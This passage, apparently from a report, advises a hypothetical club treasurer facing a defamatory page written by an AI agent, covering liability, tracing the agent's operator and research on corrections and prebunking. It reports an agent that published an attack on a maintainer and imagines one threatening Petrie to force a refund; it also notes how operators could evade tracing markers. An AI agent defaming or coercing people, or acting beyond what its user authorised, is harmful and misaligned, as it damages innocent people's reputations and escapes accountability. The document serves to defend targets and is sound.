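Most of these people complained about statements that an AI system had apparently made up. In such cases the company that runs the system is the only publisher, so correcting the system could in principle end the problem. Germain suggested to Pierre-Louis that Section 230 may not protect the company, because the statement comes from its own product rather than from a user.

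The case is harder when an assistant repeats the agent's attack but describes it accurately, for example by writing that a web page accuses Petrie of theft. Under traditional defamation law, repeating someone else's libel can be libel, but courts have not settled how that rule applies to an AI summary with a link. Even if Petrie won, the ruling might cover only one company's assistant, and other assistants could still use the page. She would do better to deal with the page first, which means dealing with whoever is responsible for the agent.

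### Finding the person behind an agent

Petrie can guess who that is, since only one former member was asking for a refund. Many targets would have no idea. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) that the evidence is split between the victim and the company that provides the model. The victim can see what the agent did but not which company's model it used or which customer was paying. The company has records of the customer's account and everything sent to the model, but it doesn't know which session produced the attack.

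They propose planting a marker that both sides can recognise. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as an odd reference code in a reply to one of its emails. When the agent passes the email to its model, the code enters the company's records. The authorised body then gives the company the code and a narrow time window, and the company searches for the matching account. An operator could try to hide by using software that rewrites incoming messages to remove such codes. For those cases, the researchers use markers made from the content itself, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, which the agent can't discard without losing information it needs.

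Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when operators are not trying to hide. But the method can't find the operator of an agent that has published its attack and stopped reading. A determined attacker could also avoid it by running an open model on their own computer, because no outside company would then have records to search. The researchers say that existing methods can already trace individual incidents but are too slow for large numbers of them. An authority would also have to take an interest, and the police are unlikely to prioritize a page about a rowing club.

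#### Who should pay

Once Petrie has a name, the former member may say he only asked for his money back. A California law, AB 316, prevents people who develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying it acted autonomously. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts must still decide how to divide responsibility between user and developer, and uses the attack on Shambaugh as one of four test cases.

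Yao proposes looking for the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Courts already ask a similar question about employees. An employer is generally liable for what a driver does on a delivery, but not for what happens after the driver leaves the route to run his own errand. If the former member told the agent to put pressure on Petrie, he arguably authorised it to publish the page. If he told it only to make a polite request and it attacked her without checking with him, more of the responsibility might shift to the developer. Yao would also require developers to build agents that check their limits, ask for confirmation and keep records that a court could use.

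The main evidence would be the log of messages between the user and the agent. The former member or the AI company would hold it, so Petrie would probably have to sue to see it. If she won, she would have a court's finding that she took nothing, which would carry more weight with a search engine or an employer than her own reply. But in many courts the case would cost her far more than £4,000, and employers who searched for her name in the meantime would have made their decisions without seeing the finding.

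## Which corrections work best

A court case could take years, so for now Petrie has to rely on her own reply. She can choose how to word it, who sends it and whether to mention the former member. Researchers have tested all three choices, though mostly with stories about politicians, fires and polluted rivers.

### Three answers to one accusation

Petrie could answer the accusation of theft with any of these:

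- **A bare denial:** "I did not take any money from the club."
- **A detailed refutation:** "I did not take £4,000. The bank statement for March shows one payment of that size, and it did not go to me."
- **An alternative explanation:** "The £4,000 paid for the club's new boat. Here is the boatbuilder's invoice."

Only the last tells readers where the money went.

*Displacing misinformation about events* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2021) describes an experiment from October 2012 that shows how much the content of a correction can matter. The researchers gave 1,000 Americans short news items about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator who suddenly resigns. The control group learned nothing more. A second group also read a suggestion that a bribery investigation was the reason. A third group read the suggestion, his denial and a letter from prosecutors saying that he was not under investigation.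 A fourth group read all of that and then learned that he was leaving to run a university, and had kept quiet until its president stepped down. All participants did word puzzles to clear their short-term memory before rating him.

| What participants read | Opinion of Swensen (1 to 6), compared with control | Belief that he broke the law (1 to 5), compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion of bribery | −0.58 | +0.78 |
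| Suggestion, denial and letter | −0.39 | +0.55 |
| Suggestion, denial, letter and new job | +0.08 | +0.06 |

The denial and the letter together removed only about a third of the damage to people's opinion of Swensen. When people also learned about his new job, no damage was detectable. The result was weaker when Nyhan and Reifler weighted the sample to match the American population. The full correction then removed about three-fifths of the damage to opinion and three-quarters of the damage to belief, and its advantage over the denial on opinion could have been due to chance.

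Running a university is also a flattering reason to resign, so some participants may have liked Swensen better because he got the job. But that wouldn't easily explain why fewer of them thought he had taken bribes. Even in the fourth group, the average participant thought it "somewhat likely" that he had resigned over an investigation. FORRT's *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a 2026 replication but gives no result.

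Petrie's invoice both clears her and accounts for the money, so it serves the same purpose as the letter and the new job together. The agent's remark about the audit raises a problem closer to Swensen's, because Petrie also left a job at a time that looks suspicious. Her dated notice shows that she had decided to leave months earlier, but not why. If she left for better pay or a shorter commute, she should say so.

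An alternative explanation doesn't always remove the whole effect of a withdrawn claim. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), participants received both a detailed warning about the continued influence effect and a plausible alternative, but the claim still affected their reasoning.

A correction works better when it gives an explanation than when it only denies the claim more emphatically. In *But where's the evidence?*, Connor Desai and Reimers describe a 1994 version of the warehouse fire experiment. The correction worked somewhat better when it said that the storeroom had actually held coffee and soda cans. It worked worse when it said there was clear evidence that no paint or gas had ever been on the premises, perhaps because readers then wondered why anyone had mentioned paint. "Not a penny has ever gone missing from this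 club" could raise the same question about Petrie.

#### Whether reasons help

A refutation that gives reasons usually works better than a plain retraction. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews experiments in which this was true even when the refutation fit in a 140-character tweet.

There is at least one exception. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes a study by Lithander and colleagues of common myths about the brain. Some participants read a myth followed only by "This statement is false", while others also read an explanation. Both groups gave up the myths to about the same extent, and the effects were still similar a month later. But the participants presumably trusted the researchers to know about brains and tell the truth. Petrie's readers have less reason to believe her when she defends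 her own honesty without evidence.

### Repeating the accusation and the backfire effect

*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* found that no format was clearly best and that repeating the false claim inside the correction was not a problem. Many guides used to advise fact-checkers not to repeat a false claim, because repetition can make it seem truer. *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2017) warned that articles listing myths beside facts could strengthen the myths, but more recent experiments give little support to this warning.

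Repeating the false claim in a correction may help. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* compared corrections that showed only the false detail, only the true detail, or both with labels. After a delay, participants who had seen both believed the false headlines least, with a difference of about d = 0.2 from the next best format. Petrie can therefore write "The page says I took £4,000. That money bought the boat" without worrying that repeating the accusation will undo the correction, at least for people who have already read the page.

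The other worry is that a correction will make people believe the claim more strongly, which researchers call the backfire effect. Nyhan and Reifler (2008), in *When Corrections Fail*, reported it among some people whose political views fit the false claim, but it has not held up well in later research. *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) repeated one of Nyhan and Reifler's later studies, on vaccination, and did not find the effect. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments with more than 17,000 people during the 2020 American election, when political feeling was very strong. On average, fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate.

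Petrie can probably also disregard the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, because hardly anyone's identity depends on whether a rowing club treasurer is a thief. The former member and his closest friends may be exceptions.

### Who delivers the correction

Readers may care more about whether the person correcting a claim is honest than about whether they are an expert. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, had 53 Australian students read news reports in which somebody contradicted an earlier claim, such as that a mining company had polluted a river. They scored each student's remaining reliance on the claim from 0 to 10. The average was 5.3 when nobody contradicted it, 5.0 to 5.2 when an untrustworthy source did, and 4.3 to 4.6 when a trustworthy one did. Only the trustworthy sources made a detectable difference, and expertise had no clear effect.

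However, their second experiment, with 68 students, did not reproduce the result. Students who never read the claim scored 3.1, and those who read it without a retraction scored 4.9. The score was 5.2 after a retraction from a trustworthy source and 5.9 after one from an untrustworthy source, so neither retraction helped. *Vaccination against misinformation* also found no advantage for trustworthy correctors over expert ones.

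Ecker and Antonio suggest two reasons for the failure. Their retractions were short statements without supporting arguments, and students in the second experiment had to rate the credibility of every message, which may have made them suspicious of all corrections. Trust probably matters, but a bare denial signed by a trusted person may achieve very little.

#### People with something to gain

Expertise may have helped so little in these studies partly because of who the experts were. In an earlier bribery story by Guillory and Geraci, the "experts" who denied that a politician had taken a bribe included the politician himself and his campaign manager. Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, tested whether such experts fail to convince people because they have a stake in the answer.

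In one study, 226 people read a version of the warehouse fire story in which a police investigator reports no evidence of paint or gas. He had either more than 20 years' experience or less than one, and some participants also learned that he owned a lot of stock in the company that had the fire. Experience made his statement more believable only when he owned no stock, after controlling for how honest he seemed. Owning stock lowered his trustworthiness rating by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. In a second study, with 353 students, expertise again helped only when the investigator had no financial interest. Some of these students read that he always told the truth, even when it harmed him personally. This made him seem more trustworthy, but the effect was only about half as large if he owned stock.

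Petrie is like the experienced investigator with stock. She knows more about the club's accounts than anyone else and has the most to gain if people believe her. Her record of honesty should help her with the committee, though perhaps less than the same record would help a bystander.

She would probably do better to have someone else confirm the facts. The boatbuilder can say he received the money. The club's chair could also confirm it, and would be credible because the chair would want the £4,000 back if she had taken it. An outside accountant would be better still, because a suspicious reader might think the chair was protecting the club's name. This advice is an inference from the results for investigators and invented officials, since none of these experiments compared an accused person's own statement with the same statement from an acquaintance or an accountant.

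#### Anger and silence

Petrie is likely to be angry, and showing it could make her look guilty. *Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) found that observers treated an angry response to an accusation as a sign of guilt. But anger was actually a sign of innocence, because people were angrier when accused falsely than when accused accurately. The participants included nearly 5,000 people recruited online and 136 professionals, such as fraud investigators and auditors.

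Staying silent doesn't help, since observers thought silent suspects were at least as guilty as angry ones. The researchers caution on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's website that some guilty people may fake anger, although they saw no sign of it. For Petrie, the safest reply is a calm one, and a friend who isn't angry can read it before she posts it. This is one correction that may be worth delaying by a day.

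### Exposing the accuser

Shambaugh said in his title that an AI agent had written the attack on him. Petrie could also say that the page came from an agent acting for a man who wanted his money back. Whether this would help seems to depend on what else she can prove.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, told the warehouse fire story to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. Some read a correction saying only that the claim about paint and gas was false. Others also learned that the claim had started as a deliberate lie or an honest mistake. Neither explanation made the correction detectably more effective, and a second experiment that added a story about a van crash gave the same result. In their earlier experiment with 312 people, all three kinds of correction reduced reliance on the claim, each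 with an effect size (d) of about 1.

Other studies have found that discrediting a source does work. Connor Desai and Reimers describe one in which mock jurors were less likely to convict when they learned a taped confession was inaudible than when they learned it had been recorded without a warrant. In another, participants discounted an eyewitness who had a longstanding grudge against the suspect.

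These results may be compatible. Readers of the fire story already knew that the claim was false, so learning that somebody had lied gave them little more reason to reject it. The eyewitness's grudge was itself a reason to doubt the testimony. If so, the former member's motive adds little to Petrie's answer about the £4,000, because she has the invoice. It should help more against the claim that she refused the refund out of insecurity, which she can't disprove. Readers who know that the page came from the man she refused have a good reason to ignore what it says about her character.

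A person who knows who is behind a false accusation should say so early. In the waterworks experiment by Hey, Schaper and Bayen, information about the sources had no effect when it came late. Participants who knew nothing about the accuser believed the accusation about as readily as those who knew he was a journalist with a good record. Readers may therefore give an anonymous page more credit than it deserves until somebody tells them who is behind it.

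Attacking the former member's character as well has risks. An insult looks like anger, and discrediting the witness in the deepfake experiment made the warning less effective. Connor Desai and Reimers also cite a study by Green and Donahue in which readers learned that a report was false, either because its author had made it up or because of a mix-up. Readers thought less of the author who had lied, but the report kept influencing their beliefs equally in both cases. Petrie could likewise damage the former member's reputation without repairing her own.

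### Corrections from an AI system

Readers might find an AI system more believable than Petrie because it has no personal interest in clearing her. The best evidence that AI can correct beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Costello and colleagues in which people explained why they believed a theory and an AI system answered their particular reasons. Belief fell by about 22 per cent, and the change lasted. The effect disappeared when researchers instructed the system to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, which suggests that the counterevidence changed people's minds.

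Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot false news by themselves. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web. Their accuracy rose by 21 per cent on average with its help. But by the fourth week, they were 15.3 per cent less accurate on new items without it than at the start. The researchers had also tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

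Petrie needs an employer to judge one page correctly, not to become good at spotting false news in general, so the immediate improvement matters more to her than the later decline. But the chatbot in this study could look up events that news organisations had covered. If an assistant found only the agent's page, it might persuade the employer to believe it.

AI may also protect the person making the correction. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. Of the 50 replies that people wrote in their own voice, 36 drew at least one personal insult within 24 hours, while none of the 50 that invoked Grok did.

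That difference may not be due to Grok, because Caramancion did not assign people to use it, and those who did may have been less combative to begin with. The Grok group also included people who had only asked it whether a claim was true, which is less likely to anger others than contradicting them. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Neither study involved an accusation against a private individual, about whom Grok would have far less evidence than it has about vaccines. Grok also generated the face in the Steven Grove rumour. Petrie could reasonably check an assistant's answers about her before inviting anyone else to ask it.

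### How long a correction lasts

The effects of corrections fade quite quickly. Coppock and colleagues originally reported that 66 per cent of a fact-check's effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50 per cent after more than two. Their *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers the first figure to 48.9 per cent and withdraws the claim that an effect was still detectable after two weeks. The new estimate for that period is 34.3 per cent, but the margin of error includes zero. Only one of the six corrections they followed for that long still had a detectable effect, which had hardly faded.

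A correction's measured effect can shrink because people who saw the correction drift back towards the false belief, which is bad for Petrie. It can also shrink, without harm to Petrie, because people who never saw the correction forget the claim, which leaves less difference between the groups. In the headline experiments, some of the shrinkage came from people drifting back. Belief in the corrected headlines rose again after the delay, although it stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines.

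People who forget that a claim was false seem especially likely to start believing it again, so a reminder ought to help, but trials of accusations provide little direct evidence on whether it does. In the fire experiments that Connor Desai and Reimers review, repeating the correction did not eliminate the false claim's influence, though it could still have reduced it.

Petrie also risks reminding people of the accusation whenever she reminds them of the correction. If the committee has stopped thinking about the page, a monthly email about her innocence would bring it back to mind. A better time for a reminder is when the subject will come up anyway, such as just before the members vote on a treasurer. For future employers, a permanent page with the correction matters more than repeated announcements.

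### A ranking for belief and regard

In the corrected results from the 2020 election experiments, fact-checks changed beliefs roughly 13 times as much as they changed feelings towards the people and institutions concerned. Those feelings moved by only 0.80 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100.

The false claims had shifted those feelings by only 0.74 points, so a fact-check had very little to undo. In earlier experiments, false accusations did far more harm to the invented people, so corrections had more to undo.

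No trial has compared all the available replies, so the ranking below is partly a judgement about which would help Petrie most. It leaves out corrections by AI because nobody seems to have tested them on accusations against private individuals.

| Reply, from most to least useful | Effect on belief in the accusation | Effect on how people regard the accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain what really happened, with proof | Removed at least three-quarters of the damage to Swensen | Removed at least three-fifths, though his explanation was flattering |
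| 2. Deny it and supply a document | Removed a fifth to a third | Removed a fifth to a third |
| 3. Have someone trustworthy contradict it | Helped in one experiment but not in another | Not measured |
| 4. Give reasons without a document | Usually better than a plain retraction | Little evidence for accusations against people |
| 5. Expose the accuser's motive | Added nothing detectable to a clear correction; may help where proof is impossible | May lower regard for the accuser without helping the accused |
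| 6. Deny it in one sentence | Weak, especially from someone with an interest in the answer | Probably weak |
| 7. Deny it angrily, or say nothing when asked | Observers infer guilt | Not measured separately |

Petrie can combine the first three of these in a short statement from the club's chair saying that the £4,000 bought a boat, with the invoice attached. For the claim about her insecurity, the fifth may be her best option.

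### When a reply spreads the accusation

All of this assumes that the reader has already seen the accusation. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested fact-checks on people who had not seen the original claim. In its first experiment, some participants read only a fact-check of a false claim that was new to them. A week later, their reasoning was slightly more in line with the claim than that of people who had read neither the claim nor the fact-check, but they were no more likely to believe it when asked directly. A second experiment did not replicate the effect on reasoning.

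Correcting a false claim seems unlikely, in general, to make many new people believe it. Correcting an accusation against a person is riskier, because even denials did some harm to the political candidates in the 1980s headline studies.

If only a few people have seen the page and it doesn't appear in searches for Petrie's name, she should probably answer those people privately and keep the documents ready.

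Once the page does appear in searches for her name, a public reply becomes much safer, because most people who find the reply will also see the accusation. She can reduce the remaining risk by keeping the accusation out of the reply's title, since many people will see the title without opening the reply. "Treasurer Joan Petrie denies theft" exposes all of them to the accusation. "Joan Petrie's treasurer's report: how we paid for the new boat" can appear in the same search and lead to the same invoice, and anyone who has read the agent's page will understand why she posted it.

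## Preparing people before an attack

Inoculation, or prebunking, is meant to reach people before they read an accusation, unlike the replies considered so far, which come afterward. The idea comes from experiments William McGuire ran in the early 1960s.

McGuire compared preparing people this way to vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a form of a virus that is too weak to overwhelm it but strong enough to set off its defences. An inoculation message warns people that somebody will try to change their minds, presents a weak version of the argument and then answers it. According to *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research* (Compton, Ivanov and Hester, 2022), the message makes people realise that their opinion is vulnerable, which motivates them to think about it, talk about it and find better reasons for it.

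McGuire began with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People may hold such a belief firmly but defend it badly, because they have never had to. In most of the early experiments, hearing an objection and its answer protected people better than hearing more reasons to agree. It even helped against objections they had not been shown. Fransen (2023) repeated the first of these experiments, from 1961, with mostly consistent results.

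The club committee's trust in Petrie may be a belief of this kind. Nobody has accused her of anything before, so the members have probably never considered how they know she is honest. If McGuire was right, showing them a suspicious-looking payment and explaining what it was for would protect her better than reminding them how reliable she is.

That would be inoculation against a specific claim. Other programmes teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as emotional language or conspiratorial reasoning, whatever the topic. Their advantage is that nobody needs to predict the accusation. But a committee member who has learned to notice emotional language still doesn't know what happened to the £4,000, and an AI agent can easily write its page in a calm tone.

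### Voters in South Dakota

The closest precedent for protecting a person's reputation is *Inoculation in Political Campaign Communication* (Pfau, 1987), which tested inoculation during the 1986 South Dakota Senate race between Republican incumbent James Abdnor and Democratic challenger Tom Daschle.

Student interviewers went door to door in and around Sioux Falls. In the first week of October, they gave supporters of each candidate a message defending him against attacks that might follow. One message warned that Daschle's side would criticise Abdnor's speaking skills, then argued that senators do their real work in committees. Over the rest of the month, different interviewers returned with an attack on the candidate the voter supported. In all, 341 people read both messages, and a control group of 392 read only an attack.

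Voters then rated the candidate the attack was meant to help. On a seven-point scale, the control group gave him an average of 3.91 and the inoculated group 3.38, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (d). The control group put their chance of voting for him at 19 per cent and the inoculated group at 13 per cent.

Messages that only warned of attacks in general and praised the candidate's record worked about as well as messages that answered the particular attack, which is encouraging for someone who can't predict what an AI agent will write. But the protection faded quickly. Compared with the control group, inoculated voters rated the attacking candidate 0.79 points lower after about one week, 0.52 after two and 0.31 after three.

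Pfau measured what voters thought of the attacker, not the person under attack. That makes sense in an election, where a campaign mainly wants to stop its supporters from defecting. But Petrie has no opponent for the committee to defect to, and she would gain little if members disliked the agent's page but also stopped trusting her. The experiment also left out undecided voters, who are more like an employer who has never met Petrie.

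The comparison also has problems. More than a third of the 530 people who received the first message did not complete the second interview. Those who agreed to both interviews may have held firmer views than the control group, who only had to agree to one. Pfau's measure of whether the messages made voters feel threatened was also unreliable, so the experiment provides little evidence about why inoculation worked.

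#### Warning compared with replying

A second field experiment, during the 1988 presidential campaign, compared inoculation with refuting an attack afterwards. Voters in a midwestern city received the messages by post. According to *Efficacy of inoculation strategies in promoting resistance to political attack messages*, inoculation protected voters against the attacks, and the pattern of results suggested that it worked better than later refutation. In a book about both campaigns, Pfau and Kenski argue that the usual defences, including refutation and counterattack, are inadequate.

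This seems to conflict with the headline experiments by Brashier and colleagues, in which a "false" tag worked best when shown after people had judged the headline. But the campaign messages, unlike a tag shown in advance, gave people an argument to remember. The voters also already supported the candidate and had a reason to want an answer. Petrie's friends on the committee are in much the same position, so a warning with an explanation may work well on them. The result is less useful for predicting how strangers would react.

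### Games, videos and forgetting

Modern researchers have mostly tested inoculation against false news. In the game Bad News, players spread misinformation on a simulated social network and learn six common techniques by using them. Fifteen minutes of play increased players' resistance to real misinformation that had gone viral, according to Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?*. Researchers have also made short videos that each explain one technique, and these have reached more than five million YouTube users in the United States.

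In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) compared how long the effects of the different formats last in five experiments with 11,759 people. The text format prepared people for a specific claim, suggested by a misleading petition, that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing climate change. People who read only the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84 to 80 per cent. People who read the inoculation message before the petition raised theirs from 85 to 92 per cent.

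Some participants received a second intervention, called a booster, after eight or nine days. The table shows the effects as d, relative to people who had no inoculation.

| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | None detected | None detected |
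| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured in the final experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days. The game's effect was initially just as large, but the researchers could no longer detect it reliably after nine days. Results for the video were inconsistent. Its effect was still present after 29 days in the final experiment, but Maertens and colleagues also report that it lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

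The most useful result for Petrie comes from the final experiment, which compared two booster videos. One reminded participants how emotional manipulation works, and the other only reminded them of the threat from misinformation. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for the first group and 0.26 for the second, hardly more than the 0.23 for people who had no booster. The threat video did not even detectably increase people's motivation to resist. Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they were. A follow-up message from Petrie should therefore repeat the content that the £4,000 paid for. Reminding people that someone wants to harm her would add little.

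None of these experiments measured what participants thought of a person. People who remember a fact about climate science can use it to reject a false claim, but the experiments on withdrawn accusations suggest that someone can remember the invoice and still think a little less of Petrie.

### Whether training makes people doubt everything

A reader can reject more false stories by getting better at telling true from false, or just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose that before training, a reader rejects 60 of 100 false stories and 20 of 100 true ones. If they reject 70 false stories and 30 true ones after training, a study that counts only the false stories will show an improvement, although the reader is no better at telling the two apart.

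Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier trials of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, and concluded that when the true and false items were comparable, players called more of everything false without getting better at telling true from false. Four other teams then repeated an earlier study, adding true items. *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* reports that in all four replications, the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as belief in false ones.

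Other interventions can have the same problem as games. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

Supporters of inoculation have since replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information and did not make them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly convincing but notes that all 33 experiments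 came from the same extended research group. If their false stories were unrealistically easy to spot, for instance, adding more of the same experiments would not fix the problem.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that a trial's design can also make people more suspicious if it shows them more false items than true ones. The statement also notes that few trials have taken place outside the laboratory, and that people have to choose to take part in this kind of training. An employer is unlikely to have done so before looking up a payroll clerk.

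Training that only made people suspicious could hurt Petrie as well as help her, because readers who doubted the agent's page might also doubt her bank statement.

#### The playbook experiment

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer the newest answer to the critics in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. They turned the results into a briefing, with a reminder that a persuasive technique does not prove a claim is false.

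The title fits the results from simulated readers much better than those from people. In the simulation, the language model GPT-4o-mini played 50 American adults and rated claims. Without the briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points more believable than false ones on a seven-point scale. With the briefing, the gap was 2.06 points.

The researchers also gave versions of the briefing, or none, to 749 real Americans. The full briefing widened their gap by only 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. It did seem to help with claims on unfamiliar topics, where the gap grew by 0.42 points. The briefing did not make people more cynical, since belief in true claims was the same with or without it, even though participants saw 13 false claims and only 7 true ones. However, most of the evidence that the briefing sharpens judgement comes from a machine.

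Guo and colleagues also tested whether attackers could use the playbook. They again used only simulated readers, because they had decided against showing people that much deliberately persuasive false material. The playbook made AI-written falsehoods somewhat more believable, but briefing the readers more than offset the increase.

The briefing helped people most with unfamiliar claims, and an accusation against Petrie would be unfamiliar to almost any employer. The simulated results may also be relevant to her if employers ask an AI assistant about her, since a company could give its assistant a similar briefing. But GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the briefing covers how claims try to persuade, so an assistant could not learn from it whether Petrie had an invoice.

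### Disclosing the bad news first

Lawyers call it stealing thunder when they reveal something damaging about their own client before the other side can. In mock trials, jurors have tended to treat a defendant's past convictions more leniently when the defence mentioned them first. Volunteering the information makes a person look honest and lets them include the context in the first account people hear.

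Petrie could do this with the true part of the attack. If she told her employer that she left the housing charity three weeks before its annual audit, and that she had given notice four months earlier, her employer would learn less from the agent's page. She also wouldn't have to confirm a damaging fact that someone else had found.

She can't do the same with the theft, because she has nothing to confess. She can disclose that the club spent £4,000 in March and say what it bought, but mentioning the accusation would spread somebody else's claim. Disclosing everything an attacker might use would be worse. An AI agent can search years of someone's life for material, so Petrie would have a lot to disclose, and most of it would otherwise never have reached anyone.

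She may also be able to disclose who is behind the attack. Boman (2023) reviews research on campaigns that companies run through front groups. These campaigns can damage public attitudes, but early evidence suggests that revealing their purpose makes them less persuasive. As in the waterworks experiment, readers probably need the disclosure before they see the accusation. If the committee already knows that an agent is pressing her for a refund, the claim that she refused out of insecurity will look like part of the dispute. This may be the best use of a warning, because Petrie has no document to refute that claim later.

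### A simulated attack on a brand

Nobody seems to have run a field trial of these defences for a private individual, but a simulation of attacks on companies gives some idea of how the defences might combine. Boots (2026), in *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation*, simulated 1,000 people who could come across a false claim about a brand, believe it, share it and later accept a correction. Boots ran the model 540 times, varying the shape of the network, how much the platform promoted the claim and how the company responded.

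With no response, an average of 82 per cent of the simulated people believed the claim at its peak. Prebunking alone lowered the peak only to 79 per cent. A correction from the company once the claim had spread lowered it to 35 per cent, but 38 per cent of the people it corrected went back to believing the claim. When trusted third parties delivered the correction, the peak was higher, at 49 per cent, but only 7 per cent of the people corrected went back to believing the claim. Combining prebunking, third parties and a faster correction lowered the peak the most, to 24 per cent.

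The weak result for prebunking probably reflects repeated exposure. If each encounter with a claim has a 20 per cent chance of convincing someone, 89 per cent of people will believe it after ten encounters. If prebunking cuts the chance to 15 per cent, 80 per cent will still believe it, a reduction of about a tenth. The same prebunking would reduce belief by a quarter among people who meet the claim only once, as most readers of a page about a club treasurer would.

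A simulation like this can't show whether its assumptions are true, only what follows from them, though that can sometimes be surprising enough to be useful. Boots chose the values for how easily people are persuaded and how much they trust each source without fitting them to any real attack, and says they need testing against data. Prebunking would have done better if the model had given prebunked people more resistance. The combined strategy also corrected people sooner than the company's correction did, so its success doesn't show how much prebunking contributed.

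The model differs most from Petrie's situation in how the claim spreads. A brand's thousands of customers pass stories on to one another, but an employer who reads about Petrie will probably tell nobody outside the hiring panel.

### When a private individual can prepare

Most targets will have no chance to prepare. MJ Rathbun published its attack on Shambaugh eight hours into its run on GitHub, so even if Shambaugh had expected it, he would have had little time to warn anybody. A private individual also rarely knows what the accusation will be or who will read it. Petrie can't inoculate an employer she has not yet applied to, and as a payroll clerk she can't teach the public about manipulation.

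A threat changes this. Suppose that before publishing anything, the agent emails Petrie, threatening to publish "what happened to the club's £4,000" and send the page to her employer unless the refund arrives by Friday. It adds that people will be interested in when she left the housing charity. Petrie now knows two of the accusations and at least one intended reader, her employer.

She still has to decide whom to tell, because a warning introduces people to an accusation they might never have seen. Let p be the chance that a particular person will see the attack, s the share of the damage that a warning would prevent beyond what a prompt reply could repair, and w the harm done by the warning itself, as a share of the damage from the attack. The warning is worth sending to that person if

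p × s > w

Nobody has measured s or w for a case like this. If s were 20 per cent and w were 5 per cent, she should warn anyone with more than a one in four chance of seeing the page. Her manager's chance is well above that, since the agent has promised to send the page to her manager. So is that of the two colleagues who share the payroll inbox. The chance for someone in the warehouse who barely knows her is probably lower than one in four.

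#### The message

Petrie could send her manager this:

> I'm the volunteer treasurer of a rowing club, and we are in a dispute with a former member over a refund. An AI agent has been emailing me about it and now says it will publish a page about me and send it to you. The page will probably suggest that £4,000 went missing from the club in March. That money paid for a new boat. I've attached the bank statement and the builder's invoice, and the club's chair is happy to confirm this by phone. The page may also point out that I left my last job three weeks before an audit. That's true. The audit happens every year, and I had given notice four months earlier. My letter is attached. The page may contain other claims, or guesses about why I refused the refund. I refused because the deadline had passed, and the same rule applies to everyone. If anything arrives, please forward it to me and ask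 me about it.

The message states a weak version of the accusation, then immediately explains it and gives proof. Petrie discloses something true that looks bad only in the part about the audit. The last paragraph covers accusations she has not predicted, as Pfau's general messages did, though those went to people who already supported the candidate. She doesn't name or insult the former member, because he may not know what the agent has threatened and an angry message could make her look guilty.

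Her two colleagues need less detail. She can tell them that a page about the club's accounts may arrive in the shared inbox, that the £4,000 in question bought a boat, and that their manager has the documents. They don't need to hear about the audit unless the page mentions it. The club committee should get the full explanation, preferably from the chair, who has less to gain than she does from clearing her name.

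Posting any of this on the club's website before the attack would be a mistake. An agent that searches the web could read the explanation and choose a different accusation, and the public would learn about a charge that nobody had made yet. Petrie should also keep the agent's emails, since they would help her show that the page was a threat carried out over a refund.

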